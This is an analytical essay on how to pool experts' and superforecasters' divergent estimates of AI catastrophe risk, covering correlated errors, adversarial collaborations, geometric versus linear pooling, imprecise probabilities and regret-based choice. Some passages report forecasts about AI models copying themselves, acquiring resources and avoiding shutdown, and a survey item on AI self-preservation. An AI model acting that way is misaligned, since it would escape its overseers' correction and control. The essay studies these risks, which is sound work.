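| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

Weighting experts by their reciprocal scores could reduce their estimate of catastrophe by three quarters. Weighting the two groups by how accurately they forecast AI benchmarks would instead move the pooled figure towards the experts' 12%. However, the top fifth of experts was only five people.

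The scores may be worth taking seriously, because predicting what others think requires understanding their arguments. Hadshar also cites evidence that reciprocal accuracy correlates with accuracy on short-range questions. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Someone who misjudges how many people share their view may have heard too little from people who disagree.

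But the method is circular when the question is whether the group is right. If everyone underestimates a risk, someone can predict the group's answer well without knowing how large the risk is. Dissenters can still score well, because they can predict the majority's answer while disagreeing with it. The score does favour people with typical views who assume that others share them. In the five-forecaster example, this would favour forecaster 3, whose estimate is the median for every risk and who ranks concentration first.

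In the tournament, superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other's thinking more than insight.

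Records on ordinary questions don't clearly favour low estimates either. A reader of the tournament announcement noted that Samotsvety and the Metaculus community had done very well in forecasting contests and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this was a small and possibly unrepresentative selection. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel on AI should eventually provide a larger selection. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers say they hope to identify the most accurate forecasters of AI progress and see what they believe about other topics.

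### No comparable record for concentration risk

The resolved questions described here cover AI capabilities, company revenue, weapons and climate technology, but none tests forecasts of AI-enabled concentration of power. The institute's question about authoritarian governments among the largest economies comes closest, but it does not resolve until 2040 and does not cover whether AI was responsible. Superforecasters' older records on geopolitical events may be relevant to coups in general, though they don't show who can judge how much easier AI would make a coup.

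An analyst could use track-record weights for misalignment and misuse, and equal weights for concentration. If the sceptics have the better record, the five-forecaster example gives 0.6% for misalignment, 3.6% for misuse and 5.3% for concentration. Concentration ranks first because forecasters 1 and 2 still influence its estimate but no longer influence the other two. Applying the sceptics' weights to all three risks would put misuse first instead, but this assumes that a good record on other subjects is evidence that a forecaster can judge who might seize power with AI.

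## Telling noise from disagreement between worldviews

Averaging forecasts makes them more accurate when the forecasters make unrelated mistakes, because those mistakes mostly cancel. But if the forecasters disagree because they see the world differently, adding more of them may not bring the average any closer to the truth.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the simplest model of noise, each estimate is the truth plus an independent error:

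estimate = truth + error

If forecasters disagree only because of noise, each estimate is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. The truth here is the probability that a perfect reasoner with all the available evidence would give. If each error has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n estimates has a variance of σ²/n. For example, if a hundred forecasters are each typically off by ten percentage points, their average is typically off by only one.

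A worldview is a connected set of background assumptions that moves a person's answers to many questions together. People who share a worldview also share its errors. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their estimates then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

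With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Two independent forecasters would give 0.5, so these 100 are worth about two. Adding a million more would barely help, because the figure cannot fall below the correlation, ρ.

Two opposing camps produce a correlation of about this size. Suppose 50 of the 100 forecasters share one error, the other 50 share another, and the two errors are unrelated. The average correlation over all pairs is then 49/99, and the formula gives exactly 0.5, the same as for two independent forecasters.

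Errors that all forecasters share also don't show up in the spread of their estimates. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of seven points and the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who assumes independence will expect the average to be off by 0.7 points, but it will typically be off by about seven, because half of each forecaster's error variance is shared.

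The arithmetic mean isn't always the right way to pool estimates, even when they differ only because of noise. Suppose the right answer is 2%, half the forecasters overstate the odds by a factor of ten, and the other half understate them by the same factor. They report 16.9% and 0.2%. These errors cancel in log odds, so the geometric pool gives 2%, while the arithmetic mean gives 8.6%. If the errors were symmetric in percentage points, the arithmetic mean would be right.

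### Different definitions, evidence and values

Some people who disagree about AI catastrophe may be answering different questions, since "doom" has no single meaning. Their disagreement is then neither noise nor a clash of worldviews. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is also no standard method for estimating the probability of doom. Lohn gives the example of a die with a star on one face and several faces nobody has seen. Someone might answer 1/6 if asked how confident they are that a star will come up and 4/6 if asked whether one could, and averaging the two answers would be pointless.

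A report can also misstate the question that people answered. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a result that the institute first presented as an ordinary probability. The survey had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. An expert who was almost certain that progress would be slow could still have answered 23% if they expected the panel to be divided.

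People may also disagree because they have different evidence, in which case talking should help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs must assign equal probabilities once their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. But people with different worldviews don't start with the same beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

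People's values affect what they want to do about a risk, and also the probability they assign to it when the definition of catastrophe depends on what counts as bad. One forecaster might call a future run by AI systems a disaster, while another might welcome it. They could expect the same events and still report very different risks.

### What each explanation would lead us to expect

An analyst who has fixed the definitions can look for four signs.

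| Test | Noise | Different evidence | Different worldviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do views converge after people exchange arguments? | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Do the answers form clusters? | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Do one person's answers to separate questions move together? | No | On related questions | On many questions |
| Would foreseeable evidence close the gap? | Mostly | Mostly | Very little |

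No single test is decisive. People may hold to their views because they are stubborn, and changing one's mind is hard even when experiments can settle the matter. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had worked on joint studies with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

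### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most thorough attempt to apply such tests to AI risk was the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, run in April and May 2023 and reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

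Participants read background material, argued in an online forum and held one-on-one video calls with members of the other group. In the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remained or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, so the study provides little information about the risk of concentrated power.

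| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but only from 2.5 to 2.3 units in log odds. Even this small change overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had become much stronger during the project.

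Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists they wrote for their opponents closely matched the ones their opponents wrote for themselves. Some still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. As in the 2022 tournament, discussion alone did not lead people to agree.

The study can't show whether experts in general form clusters, because the organisers chose people from opposite ends of the range. The clusters are also clearer on some scales than on others. The sceptics' estimates all lie within two percentage points of one another, but in log odds they span 4.3 units, nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians.

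There was also noise within the groups. Concerned participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI first killed people in two separate and increasingly deadly incidents. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour on a more detailed version. The odds fell by a factor of about three, which is a large change for such similar questions, but the odds of the concerned and sceptical medians differ by a factor of about 200.

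### Questions that might change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They turned the best into 33 quick forecasting questions and four that participants studied in depth, nearly all resolving by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event it described would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

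The most promising question was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Even this question would settle little between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptic put catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic's estimate would hardly change. If METR did not find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted these results by the pair's combined estimate of how likely each was, and expected the question to remove about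 5% of the disagreement.

Answers to most of the other questions would narrow the gap between the groups by less, and some would widen it. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6% if that happened and raise it to 32% if it didn't. The median sceptic's estimate would not change either way. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people who thought like them would change their minds.

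Participants sometimes disagreed about whether a piece of evidence would raise or lower the risk. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants said this would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. Consistent handling of shared evidence is a reason to choose the geometric pool only if forecasters agree about what that evidence means.

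A surprising success by AI might do little to change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved very hard ones, including a Millennium Prize problem. But the sceptics had said that such a success would leave their median risk estimate at 0.12%, and the concerned participants had said it would leave theirs at 20%.

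However, the test is somewhat unfair to sceptics. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because their current estimate must equal the average of their possible future ones. A low estimate therefore limits how much change a sceptic can expect, even one who would respond sensibly to a shock. The median sceptic would have moved tenfold, to 1%, if METR had found the dangerous abilities. Participants also considered one question at a time, so the study can't show how several surprises together would change their estimates.

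### Long chains and different deadlines

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned participants applied it to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

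One concerned participant described the difference as a choice of default. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those. Suppose there are five such things, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 50% chance. The first method gives a 3% chance of catastrophe, and the second gives 97%. Adding more people who use the same method would not correct the error, because they would all make it too.

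Part of the disagreement was about timing and severity. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be hard for AI to kill everyone. The table pools the two groups' medians with equal weight for outcomes that are progressively less extreme or have a later deadline. The wider set of bad outcomes includes extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being.

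| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Any of the same set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

The linear pool is six times the geometric pool in the first row and almost equal to it in the last. An organiser can therefore make the choice of pooling rule matter much less by asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period. This doesn't resolve the original disagreement, and a funder who cares mainly about extinction this century still needs the answer in the first row. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the focus on extinction was misleading, because they considered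 extremely bad outcomes about five times as likely as extinction.

### Pooling two camps

If both camps put some rival risk at 4%, existential catastrophe from AI ranks above it in the linear pool (10.1%) and below it in the geometric pool (1.7%). Both pools give the camps equal weight because the organisers recruited 11 people for each. Nobody knows what share of qualified experts belongs to either camp, or who would count as qualified.

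Suppose everyone in the concerned camp says 20% and everyone in the sceptical camp says 0.12%. The table shows what share of the panel must be in the concerned camp for AI to rank above the rival risk, which is at 4%.

| Rule | Concerned share needed |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | More than 20% |
| Median | More than 50% |
| Geometric pool | More than 66% |

Every pooling rule's result depends on which forecasters are invited, but the median changes most abruptly. With 12 sceptics and 11 concerned forecasters, it is 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned forecaster raises it to 20%, enough to change which risk ranks first.

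The real groups were less uniform, so their combined median was more stable. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, so the median of all 22 answers was 2.2%, a figure set by the two people least typical of their groups. If the answers differed only because of noise around a single truth, the people in the middle would usually be closest to it, but when the answers come from two camps, there is no particular reason to trust those people more than the others.

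### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning to find out whether experts also form camps when they are not chosen for their disagreement. About two thirds were academic researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

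Answers to some of the statements were correlated. People who thought they could always turn AI off also tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

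This is evidence of connected beliefs, but weaker evidence of two separate camps. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The same pattern could come from experts whose views are spread evenly from very relaxed to very worried. Some of the statements are also so close in meaning that any consistent person would answer them similarly. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

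Field also offers a different explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from things like staying switched on and acquiring resources. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

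If unfamiliarity were the main cause, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on their beliefs. But reading for less than five minutes is a weak test. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks, and they barely changed their minds. Unfamiliarity may explain some scepticism among AI researchers in general, but it doesn't explain the views of those 11 people. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried.

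Newer evidence suggests the same conclusion but does not settle how many camps there are. In the late 2025 survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts' comments on misalignment also suggested that they were imagining different technologies. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, though the gap was widest for AI. Independent errors would not all go in the same direction, so this pattern hints that the differences extend beyond AI.

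### The case against averaging different models

In *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), the climate researcher David Keith argued that analysts often should not average the estimates of experts who disagree about how the world works. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If eight of ten panelists use one climate model and two use another, the split may reflect where they trained or who invited them. Analysts who average the ten estimates give the models weights of 80% and 20%, as if the split were evidence about the climate.

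In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014), Granger Morgan similarly advised against combining experts' judgements when they rest on very different models or will go into a nonlinear calculation. In such a calculation, averaging the inputs generally gives a different result from averaging the outputs, as with the institution's expected lifetime in the earlier example. Morgan preferred to work through the consequences of each expert's view separately and see whether the differences mattered.

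One answer to Keith is that the argument only counts against weighting by headcount. Cooke's classical model weights experts by performance, so a view doesn't gain influence by being popular. But that requires a relevant track record, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. An analyst could instead choose weights that match their own confidence in each worldview. The linear pool would then be the correct average for someone who thinks exactly one of the worldviews is right, as in the bet on which game a coin flip selects. But the result would depend on the analyst's own weights, so it would be misleading to present it as what the experts think.

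A funder with one budget has to divide it somehow, and any division implies something about how likely each risk is. The funder therefore needs a probability for each risk, but that doesn't mean the probability should come from averaging a panel's estimates.

Keith's argument also requires an analyst to know which model each expert is using, but most surveys collect only the estimates. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that even excellent forecasters usually publish their figures without a complete argument or model. It calls the adversarial collaboration its best example because that study at least measured how much of the disagreement each crux explained. Without such information, an analyst who sees estimates of 0.12% and 20% can't tell whether they come from different models or from very noisy uses of the same one.

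### Whether disagreement about misuse is closer to noise

People with opposite views about whether AI will develop its own goals can still agree that a terrorist might use it. One respondent to Field's survey thought the most pressing danger was unethical corporations using AI, not evil AI destroying humanity. Disagreement about misuse might therefore depend less on worldviews than disagreement about misalignment does. The adversarial collaboration partly supports this. The table shows its groups' median estimates for 2100 and the pools of those medians.

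| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 6.0% | 0.52% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.18% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.27% | 0.12% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate is 600 times the sceptics' for extinction that AI causes intentionally, but only 17 times for extinction through misuse, so the choice of pooling rule matters much less for misuse. Both rules rank these extinction risks in the same order, with intentional extinction by AI first and misuse last, even though the sceptics considered misuse slightly more likely than intentional extinction.

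A 17-fold gap is still far too large to dismiss as noise without further evidence. The groups' estimates of the milder harm from misuse were close but not randomly scattered, since the sceptics' median was higher than at least three quarters of the concerned participants' estimates. This may be because the questions made the outcomes mutually exclusive, so a concerned participant who expected AI to cause extinction had less probability left to assign to a world in which people survived and suffered from its misuse.

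There is less evidence on concentration risk, because the collaboration did not ask about it separately. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts disagreed less about dangers with precedents, but their estimates for weapons and cyberattacks seem to have varied about as much as their estimates for power centralisation. Misuse also includes unprecedented events, such as a plague designed with AI, and forecasters may disagree about those for the same deep reasons they disagree about misalignment.

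Agreement would not prove the forecasters right about misuse either. Many of them underestimated how much AI would help people build weapons with only basic training, and an error that everyone shares does not widen the spread of estimates. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, a hundred forecasters who all put misuse near 4% would provide little more information than one. In the five-forecaster example, misuse has almost the same probability under every pooling rule, but if all five had underestimated it by half, correcting the error would raise its median from 4% to 8% and tie it with concentration for first place.

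## Whether any pooling rule can be defended when worldviews differ

A funder who thinks the five forecasters disagree because of their worldviews still has to choose what to work on. The funder could average across the worldviews, look for a compromise, refuse to produce a single number, choose the risk it would least regret choosing, or divide the money. These methods don't all rank the same risk first, and each needs an assumption that can't be derived from the estimates.

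### Worldviews as rival hypotheses

If one of the five worldviews is roughly right but the funder doesn't know which, the probability of a catastrophe is the linear pool, weighted by the funder's confidence in each worldview. The arithmetic mean was right for the same reason when a coin flip selected one of two games. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds the condition that the funder must still have no idea which expert is right after seeing their estimates. A funder who trusts forecaster 1 less because of the 60% estimate needs to lower that forecaster's weight.

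The most serious objection is that nobody supplies the weights, and Keith's argument rules out using headcounts.

But the funder may not need exact weights. Suppose forecasters 1 and 2 have equal weights, and so do the other three. On average, the first two put misalignment 35 points above misuse, and the other three put it 2.8 points below. If w is the total weight of forecasters 1 and 2, misalignment ranks above misuse when 35w > 2.8(1 − w), or w > 7.4%. At those weights it also ranks above concentration. The funder therefore only has to decide whether the two worried forecasters have more than about a 1 in 14 chance of being right.

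The threshold depends on which of the two forecasters the funder finds more credible. It is 4.8% if all of the funder's weight goes to forecaster 1 and 15.7% if it all goes to forecaster 2. A forecaster who was certain of a misalignment catastrophe and put misuse at 5% could move misalignment to first place in the pooled ranking with a weight of only 2.9%, so confident pessimists have a lot of influence. A defender of the method would reply that there is far more harm to prevent if the pessimists are right, and that overconfident forecasters should be given less weight. That is correct in principle, but there is no track record on catastrophes from which to judge how much less.

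All five worldviews could also be wrong. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is subject to state-space uncertainty, meaning that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. The funder can test how much this matters by reserving some weight for a view that nobody on the panel holds. If the reserve is 20% and the five forecasters share the rest equally, the missing view would need to put misuse 49 points above misalignment to move misuse into first place. With a reserve of 50%, a gap of just over 12 points would be enough.

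Forecasters may also have already hedged between worldviews. Suppose forecaster 1 is 80% confident in a worldview that implies a 74.5% risk and gives the other 20% to one that implies 2%. The forecaster would report an overall estimate of 60%, but the correct input to the linear pool for the first worldview is 74.5%. Surveys would have to collect estimates that assume a given worldview is true.

This approach suits a funder that spends its own money, wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible and is willing to defend its weights.

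### The geometric pool as a compromise

Geometric pooling gives misalignment a probability of 3.2%, but it is unclear how to interpret that number. None of the five forecasters believes it. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability is 16.5%.

The geometric pool's 3.2% is the figure with the smallest total squared distance from the five estimates when distance is measured in log odds. The arithmetic mean has the same property when distance is measured in percentage points. Since both are compromises, a defender of the geometric pool can't just call 3.2% a compromise and has to explain why the group should measure distance in log odds.

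Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, explains the pooled figure as the belief of the group itself, considered as a single agent that has to make plans and keep to them. Dietrich illustrates this with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. They disagree about which of them is stronger and about whether the second man has a superior weapon. Then both learn that he has no such weapon. The group assigns a value of 0.5 to a duel the first man wins, −2 to a duel the second man wins, and 0 to no duel.

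| Belief | Chance that the first man wins, before the news | After the news | Group's expected value of a duel after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 94% | |
| Second man | 15% | 50% | |
| Linear pool, then update | 50% | 83% | +0.08 |
| Update, then linear pool | 50% | 72% | −0.19 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 50% | 80% | +0.01 |

Because the linear pool lacks external Bayesianity, a group that used it might plan to hold the duel if there turned out to be no superior weapon, but cancel after learning exactly that and pooling its members' new beliefs. In the same way, a committee could promise to expand a research programme if AI systems failed a certain test, then break its promise when they did.

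Dietrich proves that the only rules for combining both beliefs and values that avoid such reversals are those that take a weighted geometric mean of the beliefs and a weighted sum of the values. The proof assumes that small changes in people's opinions don't make the group's preferences change abruptly, and that the group respects unanimous preferences when its members have the same beliefs. The result does not cover a single yes-or-no question, although it would cover the eight possible combinations of the three AI risks. It also doesn't specify the weights, so a funder who used the geometric pool would still have to choose them.

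Geometric pooling also preserves some agreements among forecasters that linear pooling loses. Suppose each forecaster thinks that misalignment and concentration catastrophes are independent. Linear pooling gives a 1.39% probability that both will happen, but multiplying the pooled probabilities of the two risks gives only 0.87%, so the risks are no longer independent in the pooled forecast. A geometric pool of the four possible combinations would keep them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes this objection to linear pooling with a general example.

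Whether the connection is a mistake depends on what the pool is for. If the worldviews are rival hypotheses, the connection is real, because a concentration catastrophe would be evidence for the forecasters who thought one likely, and so would raise the probability of a misalignment catastrophe from 16.5% to 26%. If the pool is meant to be a position all five members could defend, it is odd for it to contradict something they all believe.

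The strongest objection to the group-agent defence is that a group can follow its plans faithfully and still be badly wrong about the risk. Consistency over time matters to a standing committee that must publish one position and revise it for years, but much less to a funder making one large decision, who mainly needs to know how likely the catastrophe is.

### Keeping the whole set of probabilities

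Both averages hide the disagreement. The funder could instead keep the five sets of estimates separate. Theories of imprecise probability, in their best-known form, represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has precise probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem, and the committee holds only the opinions that all its members share.

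In the five-forecaster example, the set gives 0.1% to 60% for misalignment, 3% to 5% for misuse and 0.05% to 10% for concentration. Two ranges can overlap even when every forecaster ranks the same risk higher, so the funder should compare the risks one forecaster at a time. Here, the five forecasters do not all agree on the order of any two risks, so the set gives no ranking.

Having no ranking is different from having a tie. If two risks were tied, a small increase in the estimate for one would put it ahead. Here, all five forecasters could raise their estimates for misuse by a tenth of a percentage point and there would still be no ranking.

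The set can also include weighted averages of the five original opinions. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society's set consists of weighted averages of individual beliefs, so it adds no uncertainty beyond the members' disagreement. A funder could keep only the averages whose weights it considers reasonable. If those weights always gave forecasters 1 and 2 a combined total of more than 7.4%, divided between them as before, misalignment would rank first throughout the set.

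Critics object that such sets respond strangely to evidence. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White can be adapted to show this. Someone who knows the future writes the true answer to "Will misaligned AI cause a catastrophe?" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side. They hide which side is which and toss the coin, and "yes" lands face up. Before seeing this, all five forecasters gave heads a 50% chance. Now the coin shows heads only if "yes" is true, so each forecaster must give heads the same probability as catastrophe, which is 60% for forecaster 1 and 0.1% for forecaster 5. This effect, in which evidence turns agreement into disagreement, is called dilation. None of the forecasters has reasoned badly, even though the result looks like a flaw.

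A related problem, belief inertia, arises when the set contains every probability from 0% to 100%, because no amount of ordinary evidence can then narrow it. Evidence can shift a set that excludes the extremes. For example, evidence a thousand times as likely if a misalignment catastrophe is coming than if one is not would change the range of 0.1% to 60% into about 50% to 99.9%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of such sets.

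Decisions are a harder problem. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. If equal effort removes an equal share of any risk, the rule allows the funder to work on any of the three. It would at least exclude a fourth risk that all five forecasters put at 2%, since they all think misuse is more likely. Peter Walley favoured a rule that allows even more options. In a thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley defends imprecise probability but reaches largely negative conclusions about decisions, because he thinks they are inevitably difficult when uncertainty is this severe.

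Adam Elga gave an example in which this permissiveness seems irrational. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet could have an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so a permissive rule allows the person to refuse both. Elga concluded that rational people must have precise probabilities. Critics pointed out that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both, and Elga accepted this in a correction. The example shows why funders should compare whole portfolios of grants instead of judging each grant as it arrives.

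Keeping the set is best for informing people who will make their own decisions, such as legislators, and for checking whether a proposal is good under every worldview. It doesn't show a funder with only one grant which of the three risks to choose.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn's brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* proposes another alternative to a single probability. Each expert divides a total confidence of one among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 − N, what remains after removing the evidence against it. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out I.

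The same probability can then reflect very different opinions. An expert who reports 25% might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or they might mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

Experts who report very different probabilities can also have the same Belief. Lohn considers a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25%. Both could have C = 0.0005, with N = 0.4995 for the sceptic and N = 0.0015 for the worried expert. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim that real experts are like this, and the two camps' arguments in the adversarial collaboration suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for one.

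Lohn describes two rules from Dempster-Shafer evidence theory for combining the estimates of independent experts. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to safety, and another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, for both Belief and Plausibility.

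If the two experts instead treat everything beyond their 15% and 20% as unknown, their estimates don't conflict. Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%, and Plausibility is 100%.

Lohn does not rank the three AI risks, but the five-forecaster example shows how much depends on what the remainder means.

| Meaning of the remainder | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (Belief) | 69% | 19% | 24% | Misalignment |
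| Certainty of safety (Belief, Dempster's rule) | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 590 million | Misuse |

The figures in the second row are absurdly low because Dempster's rule treats the five forecasters as independent sources of evidence. All of them put misuse between 3% and 5%, so the rule counts five separate reasons to think it unlikely. But AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling applied to C, N and I, which again raises the question of what the compromise means.

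Lohn concedes that the methods can give differing and sometimes paradoxical results, and that the new figures are as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as probabilities are. The brief's most useful proposal is a simpler one, that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers would show whether a low estimate comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger, and so whether more research might change it.

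### Choosing by regret

A funder who can't assign weights might try to avoid a choice that turns out to be terrible on any of the five worldviews. Suppose equal effort removes an equal share of any risk, so the benefit of working on a risk is proportional to its probability. The funder's regret, according to a forecaster, is the benefit of the best choice minus the benefit of the choice it made. If the funder works on misuse, for example, its regret according to forecaster 1 is 60 − 5 = 55 points. The funder picks the choice whose largest regret across the five forecasters is smallest.

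Regret can also be a ratio, the benefit of the best choice divided by the benefit of the choice made. By forecaster 1's estimates, choosing misuse gives a ratio of 60/5 = 12.

| Choice | Largest regret in points | Forecaster | Largest ratio | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 6 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Misuse | 55 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Concentration | 52 | 1 | 60 | 5 |

A funder who minimises the largest absolute regret picks misalignment, while one who minimises the largest ratio picks misuse. This is the same dispute as the one between the arithmetic mean and the geometric pool, since absolute regret compares percentage points and the alternative compares ratios. If the funder cares about how many lives are saved, absolute regret is easier to defend, because losing 55 points of risk reduction is much worse than losing three. Ratios make more sense if the funder wants to give each worldview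 a fair share of what it could have had.

Neither version uses weights, but both depend heavily on who is on the panel, because a single forecaster with an extreme opinion can determine the result, however implausible that opinion is. If forecaster 5 put misalignment at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the largest ratio for that risk would fall from 30 to 10, and the ratio rule would pick misalignment.

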